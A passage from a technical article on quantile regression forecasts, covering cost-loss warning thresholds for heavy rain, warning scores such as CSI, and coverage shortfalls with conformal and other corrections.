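|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air pollution | 252,481 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Driving times | 1,000 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 | −0.3% | −0.6% |
| Wine ratings | 84,641 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| Puzzle loan times | 936 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | +1.5% | −2.8% |

The median forecast got worse in the air pollution test, which is the most relevant to the rainfall study because it adds two similar upper levels to the median. The increases in error for air pollution and puzzles are several times the reported uncertainty, while the small improvement for driving times is within it. Training on all levels helped most on the two small datasets, which fits the idea that extra quantiles act as regularisation, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

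Simulations by Narayan and colleagues suggest that joint training is riskier when outcomes are skewed. With mild, symmetric noise and 100 examples, the median's squared error was 0.46 when training weighted all levels equally and 0.63 when it concentrated almost entirely on the median. With strongly skewed noise and 1,000 examples, equal weighting did worse, with an error of 0.95 against 0.42. They explain that the erratic tails made the model fit the median less well. Rainfall is also strongly skewed, but a large network with separate outputs may be less vulnerable than a model in which the levels share almost everything.

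*ConquerNet* (Luo, Wu and Wu, 2026) also shows a trade-off, using simulated data with known quantiles and networks trained at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. Averaged over 50 trials, joint training made the two outer quantiles much more accurate but the three middle ones, including the median, slightly less accurate. The network prevents crossing by building each quantile from the one below it, so errors in the lowest quantile can carry over to the median. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from this design and not from shared features.

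Two Bayesian studies got different results for joint training, but both scored all the quantile levels together, so they provide little evidence about the median. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) found that joint models consistently beat independent ones on economic data. *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) compared joint and separate fits at seven levels on eight kinds of simulated series. The joint fits had a better average score in nine of 16 comparisons, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. An echo state network keeps its internal layers fixed at random values and fits only the output layer, so the extra levels can't improve its features. If the auxiliary-task explanation is right, we would expect little gain here.

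### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

A new rainfall experiment could start with a network trained on the median alone and change one thing at a time. Each version would need the same amount of tuning and perhaps ten training runs, all reported. The table lists the most useful changes.

| Change | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Train the shared layers with and without the upper levels, freeze them, then fit a new median output to each | The layers trained with upper levels give a lower absolute error | The upper levels improve the features |
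| Adjust the median-only forecasts with a curve fitted to held-out data to minimise squared error | Most of the gap in squared error disappears | The multi-quantile median was mainly closer to the mean |
| Replace the two upper outputs with two more medians of the same weight | The forecast improves just as much | The gain comes from extra outputs or larger updates, not from the upper levels |
| Train on a quarter, a half and all of the samples | The gain shrinks as the data grow | The upper levels mainly reduce overfitting |

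The frozen-layer test matters most for the auxiliary-task explanation because it gives both medians the same loss and the same kind of output, so the upper levels can affect the result only through the features. Testing on drier scenes as well would show whether the gain extends beyond widespread rain. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon have published their code, so other researchers could build on the original setup.

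## When is a high quantile the better basis for a warning?

A more accurate median doesn't necessarily lead to better warnings. Suppose again that the hospital calls in extra donors when it expects demand above 8 units. Demand passed 8 on two of the ten recorded days, so the chance is 20%. A planner who goes by the median of 3 units never calls, while one who goes by the 0.9 quantile of 10 units always does. Both forecasts are correct, and the better choice depends on how bad a shortage is compared with the burden of calling in donors.

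### Two forms of the same rule

Let θ be the warning threshold and F(θ), as before, the probability of an outcome at or below it. Since the τ-quantile q_τ is the smallest q for which F(q) ≥ τ, it can't be above θ if F(θ) is at least τ, and it must be above θ if F(θ) is less than τ. Therefore

q_τ > θ exactly when P(Y > θ) > 1 − τ.

Warning when the 0.9 quantile exceeds the threshold is the same as warning when the outcome has more than a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. This cutoff is 5% for the 0.95 quantile and 50% for the median.

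A forecaster who knows the whole distribution can issue either a quantile or the probability of exceeding a threshold, but they suit different groups of users. A map of 0.9 quantiles works for everyone with a cost ratio of 9, whether they worry about 0.5 mm of rain an hour or 20 mm. If users share a threshold of 20 mm an hour but have different cost ratios, a map of the probability of exceeding that threshold works for all of them.

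### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually derive the minimum probability from the cost-loss model. Protective action costs C whether or not the event happens. Without it, the event causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, acting costs C and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > C/L.

The quantile level to use for a warning is τ = 1 − C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss from a miss. Suppose a hospital has 8 units of blood in stock, calling donors costs 500 euros and a shortage costs 5,000. The hospital should call donors when the chance of a shortage exceeds 10%, which is equivalent to the 0.9 quantile of demand exceeding 8 units.

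The cost ratio in this example is 9, although L is ten times C. Even a planner with perfect foresight would pay 500 euros to prevent the shortage, so a miss costs only an extra 4,500 euros, and a false alarm costs 500. In general, the ratio is r = (L − C)/C, and r/(r + 1) gives the same level as 1 − C/L.

In this model, acting prevents the whole loss. If the donors could prevent only half of it, the planner should use 2,500 euros for L, which raises the minimum probability to 20% and lowers the quantile level to 0.8.

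*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) derives the same rule for a bet. Someone who stakes 1 euro and gets back 10 if the outcome exceeds θ should bet when the 0.9 quantile of their own forecast is above θ. *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts* (Keith and Mason, 2002) examines warnings of bad weather at airports and finds that the best probability threshold for acting depends only on the costs of misses and false alarms. The forecaster's skill and the frequency of the event affect how much the forecasts are worth, but not this threshold. The result holds only if the stated probabilities are accurate.

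### Why a median misses most rare events

Forecasters can seldom be more than 50% sure of a rare event in advance, so a median forecast seldom triggers a warning. Taggart and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the outcome is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The forecaster knows the first part and the correct distribution of the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

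Suppose the event happens 1% of the time and the unknown part has half the standard deviation of the outcome. The median then exceeds the threshold on only 0.36% of occasions. Even if every one of those warnings were right, they would catch barely a third of the events. For every 100 events, the two levels give:

| Warning rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median above the threshold | 25 | 75 | 12 |
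| 0.9 quantile above the threshold | 74 | 26 | 185 |

The 0.9 quantile catches 49 more events than the other quantile but also gives 173 more false alarms, or about 3.5 for each extra event caught. It's therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A user for whom a miss is 3.5 times as bad would do better still with the 0.78 quantile, but that isn't available from a network that outputs only these two levels.

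The table also shows that the numbers of misses and false alarms are a poor guide to the relative costs on which a warning rule is based. Warning on the median is right when both errors cost the same, yet it produces six times as many misses as false alarms. The expected costs of warning and not warning are equal only in borderline cases. A borderline warning from the 0.9 quantile has a 10% chance of being right, or nine false alarms per hit, but most warnings are more likely to be right than that, so the average is 2.5 false alarms per hit. Taggart and colleagues found that estimating the cost ratio from such counts is least reliable when events are rare and forecasts are inaccurate.

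### The pinball loss as a sum of warning penalties

A network trained with the pinball loss learns to warn at every threshold at once. Suppose a warning service charges τ for each miss and 1 − τ for each false alarm. For a forecast q and an outcome y, the penalty at threshold θ is

- τ if q ≤ θ < y, which is a miss
- 1 − τ if y ≤ θ < q, which is a false alarm
- 0 otherwise.

If the forecast q is below the outcome y, there is a miss at every threshold from q up to y, and the penalties add up to τ(y − q). If the forecast is too high, they add up to (1 − τ)(q − y). This total is the pinball loss. With a forecast of 10 units and demand of 18, the hospital has a miss at each of the eight thresholds from 10 to 17, so at τ = 0.9 the loss is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2.

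The sum gives equal weight to every millimetre of rain, so a low total doesn't guarantee good warnings at 20 mm an hour. Light rain is far more common than heavy rain, so a network can lower its average loss by forecasting light rain better even if its forecasts of heavy rain get worse.

A developer can give more weight to the thresholds that matter without changing the quantile that the network learns. Weighting outcomes, by contrast, shifted the quantiles in the Belgian power forecasts. Ehm and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every loss for which the τ-quantile is the best forecast is a weighted sum of these penalties, one for each threshold. If one forecast's average penalty is no higher than another's at every threshold, it is therefore at least as good under every loss in the class.

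### Heavy rain in the Netherlands

The Dutch rainfall study tested the median and upper quantiles as warnings. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon counted an event whenever rain in a map cell reached a threshold, and a warning whenever the forecast for that cell did. They reported three scores, averaged over the forecast hour. The probability of detection (POD) is the share of events that were forecast, the false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings with no event, and the critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

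Comparing costs requires converting these scores into numbers of errors. For each observed event, there are 1 − POD misses and POD × FAR/(1 − FAR) false alarms. The last two columns give these numbers per 100 observed events.

| Threshold | Output | POD | FAR | CSI | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/h | Median | 0.795 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 21 | 23 |
| 0.5 mm/h | 0.9 | 0.970 | 0.439 | 0.552 | 3 | 76 |
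| 0.5 mm/h | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.493 | 0.503 | 2 | 96 |
| 10 mm/h | Median | 0.144 | 0.646 | 0.117 | 86 | 26 |
| 10 mm/h | 0.9 | 0.456 | 0.788 | 0.174 | 54 | 169 |
| 10 mm/h | 0.95 | 0.563 | 0.831 | 0.153 | 44 | 277 |
| 20 mm/h | Median | 0.076 | 0.797 | 0.060 | 92 | 30 |
| 20 mm/h | 0.9 | 0.282 | 0.859 | 0.107 | 72 | 172 |
| 20 mm/h | 0.95 | 0.376 | 0.890 | 0.096 | 62 | 304 |

At 20 mm/h, moving from the median to the 0.9 output prevents about 21 misses and adds 142 false alarms. The 0.9 output is therefore cheaper if a miss costs more than about 7 false alarms. Moving on to 0.95 prevents about 9 more misses and adds 132 false alarms, which pays off above a ratio of about 14. The break-even ratios at the other thresholds are:

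| Threshold | 0.9 beats the median above | 0.95 beats 0.9 above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/h | 3 | 13 |
| 10 mm/h | 5 | 10 |
| 20 mm/h | 7 | 14 |

These ratios are approximate because they come from scores averaged over the forecast hour, and a ratio of averages isn't the average of the ratios. The error is probably small for the hour as a whole, because calculating the CSI at 20 mm/h from the averaged POD and FAR gives values 2% to 3% below the reported ones. But the ratios could differ quite a bit between forecasts made five minutes ahead and an hour ahead. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon found that the upper quantiles' advantage in CSI was clearest for heavy rain at longer lead times.

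Even the right output may reduce the total cost only slightly. For a user with a cost ratio of 9, the total cost at 20 mm/h, measured in false alarms per event, is 8.6 with the median, 8.2 with the 0.9 output, 8.7 with the 0.95 output and 9 with no warnings. The 0.9 output is the best choice, but it costs only 5% less than the median and 9% less than never warning, because it still misses 72% of the events. At a ratio of 19, the best choice is the 0.95 output, which costs 17% less than the median.

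The median is a poor basis for heavy-rain warnings, even for users who dislike false alarms. At 20 mm/h it gives nearly four false alarms for each hit, so anyone with a cost ratio below about 3.9 would do better never to warn. A correct median would exceed 20 mm/h only when such rain was more likely than not, so at least half of its warnings would be right. Only 20% were right, which suggests that the median output is too high when it predicts heavy rain.

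The upper outputs pass a similar check. If the quantiles are correct, events that trigger a warning from the 0.9 output but not from the median should have probabilities between 10% and 50%, and about 13% of these extra warnings were right. The further warnings from the 0.95 output should have probabilities between 5% and 10%, and about 7% were right. This is only a rough test, because a group of warnings can have the right average even if some of the individual probabilities are much too high or too low.

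These numbers are hard to apply to real warnings for two reasons. The study treats each square kilometre separately, so a storm forecast a few kilometres from its true path produces both misses and false alarms, even if a warning for the whole district would have been right. The study also includes only scenes with widespread rain, and false alarms may be more or less common in other weather.

A more basic problem is that van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon used the same rainfall threshold for every output. Any forecaster can catch more events by lowering the warning threshold on an ordinary forecast, for instance from 20 mm/h to 8. A fair test would lower the threshold for the median and for the network trained on squared error until each gave as many false alarms as the 0.9 output, and then compare the misses. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the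 upper quantile and how much from issuing more warnings. At the same threshold, the median had fewer misses than the squared-error network (92 against 95 per 100 events) and fewer false alarms (30 against 35).

### The costs implied by the critical success index

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon use CSI as their main score for events. Because the upper quantiles have higher CSI and POD, they conclude that these quantiles are better operating points for heavy rain, where a miss may cost more than a false alarm. But CSI itself implies a ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and that ratio depends on the forecaster's skill.

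To see why, suppose a forecaster has had h hits so far, and n hits, misses and false alarms in total, so the CSI is h/n. The next event has probability p. After a warning, the expected CSI is

(h + p)/(n + 1),

because the total grows by one whatever happens. Without a warning, it is

p × h/(n + 1) + (1 − p) × h/n,

because a miss adds one to the total and a correct "no" adds nothing. The first expression is at least as large as the second exactly when p/(1 − p) ≥ CSI, or

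p ≥ CSI/(1 + CSI).

Mason published this result in 1989. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses it to show that a forecaster can sometimes raise the expected CSI by stating a probability they don't believe. The rule corresponds to a quantile level of 1/(1 + CSI) and a cost ratio of 1/CSI. The table applies the rule to the highest CSI that any of the three outputs reached.

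| Threshold | Highest CSI | Output with the highest CSI | Implied level | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/h | 0.652 | Median | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 10 mm/h | 0.174 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 20 mm/h | 0.107 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 9.3 |

At each threshold, the output closest to the implied level has the highest CSI. The 0.9 output therefore has a better CSI in heavy rain partly because CSI gives a miss nine times the weight of a false alarm at 20 mm/h, but only 1.5 times the weight at 0.5 mm/h. The implied levels are estimates, since an output between the three trained levels might have a higher CSI.

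The best output for a user's costs may not follow this pattern. Someone with a cost ratio of 5 who wants to avoid even light rain should use the 0.9 output at 0.5 mm/h, although the median has a much better CSI. Someone with a ratio of 20 should use the 0.95 output at 20 mm/h, although the 0.9 output has a better CSI. Other scores can also rank the outputs differently. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four boxes of the contingency table, is slightly higher for the 0.95 output than for the 0.9 output at 20 mm/h (0.202 against 0.197).

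The F1 score used in machine learning has the same problem, because it rises and falls with CSI. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the best minimum probability for a warning is half the highest achievable F1, which is the same as Mason's threshold. This threshold can never exceed 50%, so neither score suits a user for whom false alarms are worse than misses. The threshold also falls as the forecaster gets worse. A forecaster with no skill, who gives every case the same probability, gets the best expected score by warning every time. Lipton and colleagues warn that software tuned for F1 may therefore assign rare labels to many documents when it has no useful information about them.

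CSI also fails to detect inaccurate probabilities. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* simulated ten million events with known probabilities between 0 and 50%. One forecaster stated the true probabilities, another halved them and a third doubled them. All three had the same maximum CSI, 0.214, because each could reach it by choosing a suitable threshold. But a user who wants to act above 20% and trusts the third forecaster will act once the true probability passes 10%. The forecaster who stated the true probabilities had the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

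Targets for the probability of detection (POD) and false alarm ratio (FAR) can be a poor basis for deciding when to warn. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims for a POD of at least 0.7 and a FAR of at most 0.4 in its fire weather warnings each year. Taggart and colleagues calculate that, for well-calibrated forecasts, warning above a probability of about 30% is a reasonable way to start the year. But if the POD is comfortably above its target late in the year and the FAR is too high, the best way to meet both targets is to warn only when a fire weather event is almost certain, even though the costs of misses and false alarms to the public haven't changed.

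### Scores with a fixed cost ratio

Taggart and colleagues at the Bureau designed scores that fix the ratio of the penalties for misses and false alarms in advance. The people who run a warning service choose the thresholds between warning categories, a weight for each threshold, and a single level τ. At each threshold, the penalty is τ times the weight for a miss and 1 − τ times the weight for a false alarm. The score is the sum of these penalties, so it resembles a pinball loss that counts only the chosen thresholds. A forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the category that contains the τ-quantile.

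The scores were tested on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. The hypothetical warning service had thresholds of 50 and 100 mm, with weights of 1 and 4 respectively. Its quantile level was 0.75, so the penalty for a miss was three times that for a false alarm. Giving no warning before a day with more than 100 mm carried a penalty of 0.75 × (1 + 4) = 3.75. Warning of more than 50 mm on a drier day carried a penalty of 0.25.

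An automated system and the Bureau's official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, had almost the same average scores one day ahead, but their errors were very different. Of the 524 cases with more than 50 mm, the automated system missed 296 and the official forecasts missed 178. The official forecasts had 531 false alarms, compared with 205 for the automated system. Each extra hit came with about 2.8 extra false alarms, so the two were nearly even for a user who considers a miss 3 times as bad as a false alarm. A user who considers a miss 10 times as bad would clearly prefer the official forecasts at this threshold.

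The costs implied a quantile level of 0.75, or warning when the stated probability of heavy rain exceeded 25%, but neither system scored best at that level. When Taggart and colleagues tried other levels with the same penalties, the official forecasts scored best at 0.66 and the automated ones at 0.84. Users should have warned above 34% with the official forecasts, because these predicted heavy rain too readily, and above 16% with the automated ones, which did not predict it readily enough.

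The change improved the official score by 7% and the automated score by 3%. These figures probably overstate the gains, because they were measured on the same two years used to pick the best levels. Heavy rain was also so rare that the two systems' daily scores differed on only 32 of 731 days. Still, the example is a good reason to choose the operating point by comparing costs on held-out forecasts, even when a network has an output at exactly the right nominal level. The comparison should use the final warnings. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), a study of Australia's heatwave service, found that district warnings can be biased even if the forecast for each grid point is perfectly calibrated, especially when the service uses a quantile far from the median.

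A fixed ratio can also reveal differences that an overall score hides. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* compares the Bureau's official and automated thunderstorm forecasts for tropical waters. One day ahead, the official forecasts had a better Brier score, but they were worse for users who act at a probability between 22% and 29%. Meteorologists had regularly capped probabilities just below 30% to match a category called "thunderstorm possible". This helped people who act at 30% or more by removing false alarms, but it harmed those who act at 28%, for whom a miss is about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

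### Warning fatigue and lead time

A false alarm can do harm beyond the cost of the action it triggers, because people who have prepared for several storms that never came may ignore the next warning. At 20 mm/h in the Dutch study, 86% of the warnings from the 0.9 output were false, so a public service that used it would have to take this risk seriously.

The simplest way to allow for lost trust is to add it to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a city estimates a cost ratio of 9, then decides that lost trust doubles the cost of each false alarm. The ratio falls to 4.5, which lowers the implied quantile level from 0.9 to 0.82. At 20 mm/h in the Dutch study, warnings based on the median would then cost less than warnings based on the 0.9 output, and only slightly less than never warning. An output near 0.8 might be better than either output, but the network wasn't trained to produce one.

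How much false alarms reduce people's trust is uncertain. Taggart and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggesting that false alarms reduce trust only moderately, and that clearly stating the probability with the forecast increases trust by more. They conclude that a range of levels can suit a public service if it communicates well. This weakens the case for lowering the level sharply just to avoid false alarms, though an experiment may not capture the effect of years of false alarms.

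The best level can also change with lead time. An early warning gives people more time to prepare, but the service may have to withdraw it. Taggart and colleagues considered a service that issues its standard warnings one day ahead at a level of 0.75 and can also warn two days ahead. They assumed that withdrawing an early warning is 15 times as bad as giving no early warning before a standard one. Warning early is then better when s > 15(1 − s), where s is the probability that the next day's forecast will lead to a standard warning. This means s must exceed about 94%.

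In the New South Wales data, the best quantile level for early warnings of more than 50 mm was 0.65 for the automated system and 0.6 for the official forecasts. The service should therefore have required a probability of 35% or 40% two days ahead, compared with 25% one day ahead. Maximising CSI would instead lower the required probability at the longer lead time. Forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead, so their CSI is lower, and by Mason's rule a lower CSI means a lower minimum probability. Withdrawn warnings are a practical concern. In the heatwave study, the Bureau lowered district warning categories far more often than it raised them at short lead times.

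Some services need several quantile levels because they warn of different dangers at different probabilities. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a service for Sydney in which forecasters estimate the chance of more than 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain in a day. They sort each probability into four groups, divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. A table gives a warning colour for each combination of rainfall and probability, and the service issues the most serious colour that applies. The three boundaries correspond to quantile levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so a network with outputs at those levels could be used to choose the colour.

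The rainfall categories have to overlap for this to work. Suppose the chances of 100 to 150 mm, 150 to 200 mm and more than 200 mm are each 9%. If the service checked each range separately, it would give no warning because none reaches 10%, although the chance of more than 100 mm is 27%. But it would warn on a day with an 11% chance of 100 to 150 mm and no chance of more. Quantiles avoid this mistake because the 0.9 quantile exceeds 100 mm exactly when the total chance of more than 100 mm is above 10%.

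Taggart and Wilke also allow the table to change as the event approaches, so the same rainfall and probability can lead to a more serious warning a few hours ahead than several days ahead. The network can keep the same quantile levels while the service changes which ones it uses.

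## Do trained upper quantiles cover the share of outcomes they should?

A rule based on the 0.9 quantile works as planned only if about 90% of outcomes fall at or below the forecast. Koenker's counting property guarantees that a linear fit comes close to this on its training data. The guarantee doesn't extend to new outcomes, and often more than 10% of them exceed the forecast.

### Why coverage falls on new data

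Bai and colleagues proved in 2021 that this happens even under nearly ideal conditions. Their theorem assumes that:

- the d inputs follow a standard normal distribution
- the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, which has a smooth density and doesn't depend on the inputs
- the forecaster fits a linear function to n independent records with the pinball loss, at a level τ above 0.5
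- n and d are both large, and d/n is small.

Coverage on new data is then about

τ − (τ − 1/2) d/n.

With ten records per input, d/n is 0.1, and a fit at τ = 0.9 covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86 of new outcomes. The shape of the noise doesn't affect this approximation. The formula gives no shortfall at the median, so the problem occurs only at levels away from it.

The main cause is error in the estimated coefficients, which makes the forecast too high for some inputs and too low for others. The effects on coverage don't cancel, because more outcomes lie just below an upper quantile than just above it. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, so the true 0.9 quantile is 1.28. A forecast that is 0.5 too high covers 96.3% of outcomes, and one that is 0.5 too low covers 78.3%. If each happens half the time, the forecast is right on average but covers only 87.3% of outcomes.

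The fitted intercept also has an error, which can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise. In the theorem's setting, the effect of the coefficients always outweighs the effect of this error.

Bai and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 100 inputs and found close agreement when d/n was small. When they cut a real medical dataset down to five records per input, linear fits covered 87% of new outcomes, more than the 82% the formula gives. Coverage was also 87% when they replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones from a linear model, so a wrong model isn't the reason for the difference. Perhaps many of the 139 inputs overlapped, so the fit had less freedom than it would with 139 unrelated inputs.

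### Neural networks on small datasets

Networks can do much worse than linear fits. Bai and colleagues trained four models, three of them networks, at the 0.9 level on six datasets and measured coverage on held-out records. One network had 64 units per layer and another had 512. The third also had 512, but they trained only its last layer and left its internal layers at their random starting values.

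| Dataset | Training records | Inputs | Linear | 512 units, last layer only | 64 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
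| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

The fully trained networks covered between 63% and 89% of outcomes, and the larger one did worse on every dataset. Training only the last layer avoided most of the shortfall, which suggests that most of the overfitting occurred in the internal layers.

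The theorem doesn't cover networks, but Bai and colleagues prove a related result about extreme overfitting. If a linear model has far more inputs than records and training continues until it passes through every outcome, coverage is close to 50% whatever level the forecaster asked for, provided the noise is symmetric. An exact fit to the training outcomes gives no reason to expect the model's predictions to lie above new outcomes.

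### What the shortfall means for a decision

A forecast with 86% coverage suits a user whose cost ratio is 0.86/0.14, or about 6. The hospital asked for the 0.9 quantile because its ratio is 9, so with this forecast it would run short on 14 days in 100 instead of 10. On the crime data, the larger network's 63% coverage corresponds to a ratio of only 1.7.

The extra cost depends on why coverage is low. In the normal example, a forecast that is always slightly too low, with 87.3% coverage, raises the hospital's expected cost by 1% over that of the true quantile. The forecast that is 0.5 too high half the time and 0.5 too low the other half has the same coverage but raises the cost by 13%. Adding a constant of 0.16 to this forecast restores 90% coverage, but the cost is still 11% higher than with the true quantile. The constant corrects how often misses occur but doesn't make the forecast less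 noisy. To reduce the noise, the planner needs more data or a simpler model.

### A held-out correction

The simplest remedy is to measure the forecaster's errors on records not used to train it, then shift its forecasts accordingly. This is a form of conformal calibration called split conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019. For example, the hospital could set aside 99 days and train on the rest. It would then subtract the 0.9 forecast from actual demand on each of the 99 days, sort the differences, and add the 90th smallest to every future forecast. If that difference is 1.4 units, a forecast of 10 becomes 11.4.

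In general, with m held-out records, the planner uses the difference whose rank is τ(m + 1), rounded up. If the new day and the held-out days are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, then the new day's difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its chance of ranking 90th or lower is therefore at least 90%. This holds for any network and any distribution of demand.

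The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples. After the correction, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 held-out days and about one point with 999. At the 0.99 level, the correction requires at least 99 held-out days, and with exactly 99 it equals the largest difference between the outcome and the predicted quantile on any of those days.

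Holding out data also leaves less for training. If the hospital has only 400 records, setting aside 100 makes the original forecast noisier, and the correction can't undo that.

### Adjusting the level or the intercept

Another approach is to train at a higher level than the one the user wants. Setting Bai and colleagues' formula equal to the desired coverage τ and solving for the training level gives

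(τ − κ/2)/(1 − κ), where κ = d/n.

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, this gives 0.944. The version in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) has 1 − κ/2 in the denominator, which gives 0.895. That appears to be a slip, because using 0.895 would lower coverage further.

Their own method tests candidate levels instead of using the formula. For each level, it predicts every record from a fit to all the others and finds the share of outcomes at or below these predictions. It keeps the level whose share is closest to the target. Done directly, this would take one fit per record for each candidate level, but Gibbs and colleagues show that one fit per level is enough. Solving a linear quantile regression also produces a number for each record, called a dual variable, and its sign shows whether the record would lie above or below a forecast made without that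 record.

The additive version replaces the fitted intercept with a constant, refits the other coefficients, and chooses the constant in the same way. Unlike split conformalized quantile regression, both versions use every record for training. The shortcut applies to linear fits, but a deep network would need retraining for each omitted record, so a held-out correction is usually more practical for deep networks.

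Neither adjustment is enough when there are many inputs. In simulations at the 0.9 level, Gibbs and colleagues found that changing the level restored coverage up to d/n = 0.1, but beyond that even a level close to 1 could leave coverage too low. So they added a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the fit less sensitive to quirks of the training data.

Their theory guarantees that the estimated coverage approaches the true coverage as n and d grow together, under a linear model with normal inputs. This is weaker than a conformal guarantee, which holds for finite samples. Full conformal quantile regression, an earlier method by Gibbs and colleagues, includes a guess for the new outcome in the fit and finds the largest guess that the forecast still covers. If the records are independent and come from the same distribution, average coverage is at least τ, but the forecasts can be too high.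 Choosing the cutoff at random makes average coverage exactly τ. With a random cutoff and five records per input, the probability of a miss ranged from about half to twice the target, depending on the random draw.

Gibbs and colleagues compared these methods on predicting crime rates and how often readers shared news articles. The crime data had 400 training records and up to 99 inputs, and the news data had 200 records and up to 55 inputs. They used the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles to form intervals that should cover 90% of outcomes. Ordinary quantile regression covered far too few outcomes as the number of inputs grew, while all the corrected methods reached the target. The level and additive adjustments gave the narrowest intervals, and the randomised method gave intervals up to twice as wide as the level adjustment did.

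### Updating after each outcome

Held-out corrections can fail when conditions change, because last year's errors may be a poor guide to this year's. A forecaster can instead adjust the correction after every outcome. Let c be the amount added to the network's forecast and η the step size. The forecaster raises c by ητ after an outcome above the corrected forecast and lowers it by η(1 − τ) after any other outcome. At τ = 0.9 and η = 1 unit, the hospital raises its forecasts by 0.9 units after each day with a shortage and lowers them by 0.1 units after each day without one. The increases and decreases cancel out when one day in ten has a shortage. Training on the pinball loss would take the same steps if c were the only parameter.

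A short calculation shows what this guarantees. Over T days with N shortages, c changes by a total of

η [N − (1 − τ)T].

The share of days with a shortage therefore differs from 1 − τ by the total change in c divided by ηT. Suppose the network's own errors never exceed 20 units in either direction and c starts at zero. Once c is above 20, shortages are impossible and c must fall, so it never exceeds 20.9. Over 1,000 days, coverage is then within 2.1 percentage points of 90%, however demand changes. With a step of 0.1 units, the guarantee is only to within about 20 points, though coverage is usually much closer. Larger steps give a stronger guarantee but make the forecast fluctuate more.

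The method reacts only after a miss, and reacts late if the forecast is for several days ahead. It also controls only average coverage over time. A forecast that was far too high on nine days out of every ten and far too low on the tenth would have 90% coverage but be useless for planning.

### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

Average coverage can be good even when outcomes exceed the forecast too often in some situations, as they did on the hospital's busy days with the fixed safety margin. A conformal correction that shifts every forecast by the same amount has the same limitation.

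The hospital could calculate separate corrections for quiet and busy days, which would guarantee average coverage within each group if its days are exchangeable. But each group needs enough held-out records, and most combinations of weekday, season and planned operations occur only once, so the hospital can't calculate a separate correction for each. To make corrections that specific, it has to assume that similar days have similar distributions.

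Gibbs and colleagues measured this problem by checking whether misses were correlated with the inputs. If an input marks busy days, zero correlation and correct overall coverage together mean that coverage is also correct on busy days. Their level and additive adjustments had weaker correlations than split conformalized quantile regression, though all three had the right average coverage. Another of their methods, which replaces the random cutoff in full conformal regression with a fixed one, did best on this measure, but its intervals were wider than those of the two adjustments and it needs much more computation for each forecast.

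### Foundation models on unfamiliar data

The kind of overfitting in Bai and colleagues' theorem should matter less for time-series foundation models, because they are trained on so much data. For example, *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) trained t0-alpha, a model with 102 million parameters, on datasets containing about 150 billion time steps. But these models forecast new series, which can behave differently from the training data.

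Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models in 2025 on six datasets, including product reviews, blood glucose and patent filings. They averaged the absolute gap between stated and actual coverage over the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. On five of the datasets, the average gap was 1 to 8 percentage points for the foundation models, 6 to 12 for N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, and 13 to 20 for ARIMA, a classical statistical method. On the sixth, patent filings, every model had an average gap of 15 to 26 points.

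The foundation models' intervals weren't consistently too narrow or too wide, except for patents, where they were too narrow. Some models make long forecasts in blocks, treating each block's forecast as data for the next. Over 256 steps, all of these models' intervals were too narrow. When the models used short blocks of 16 or 32 steps and followed a separate path for each quantile, coverage was often at least 15 percentage points lower than stated.

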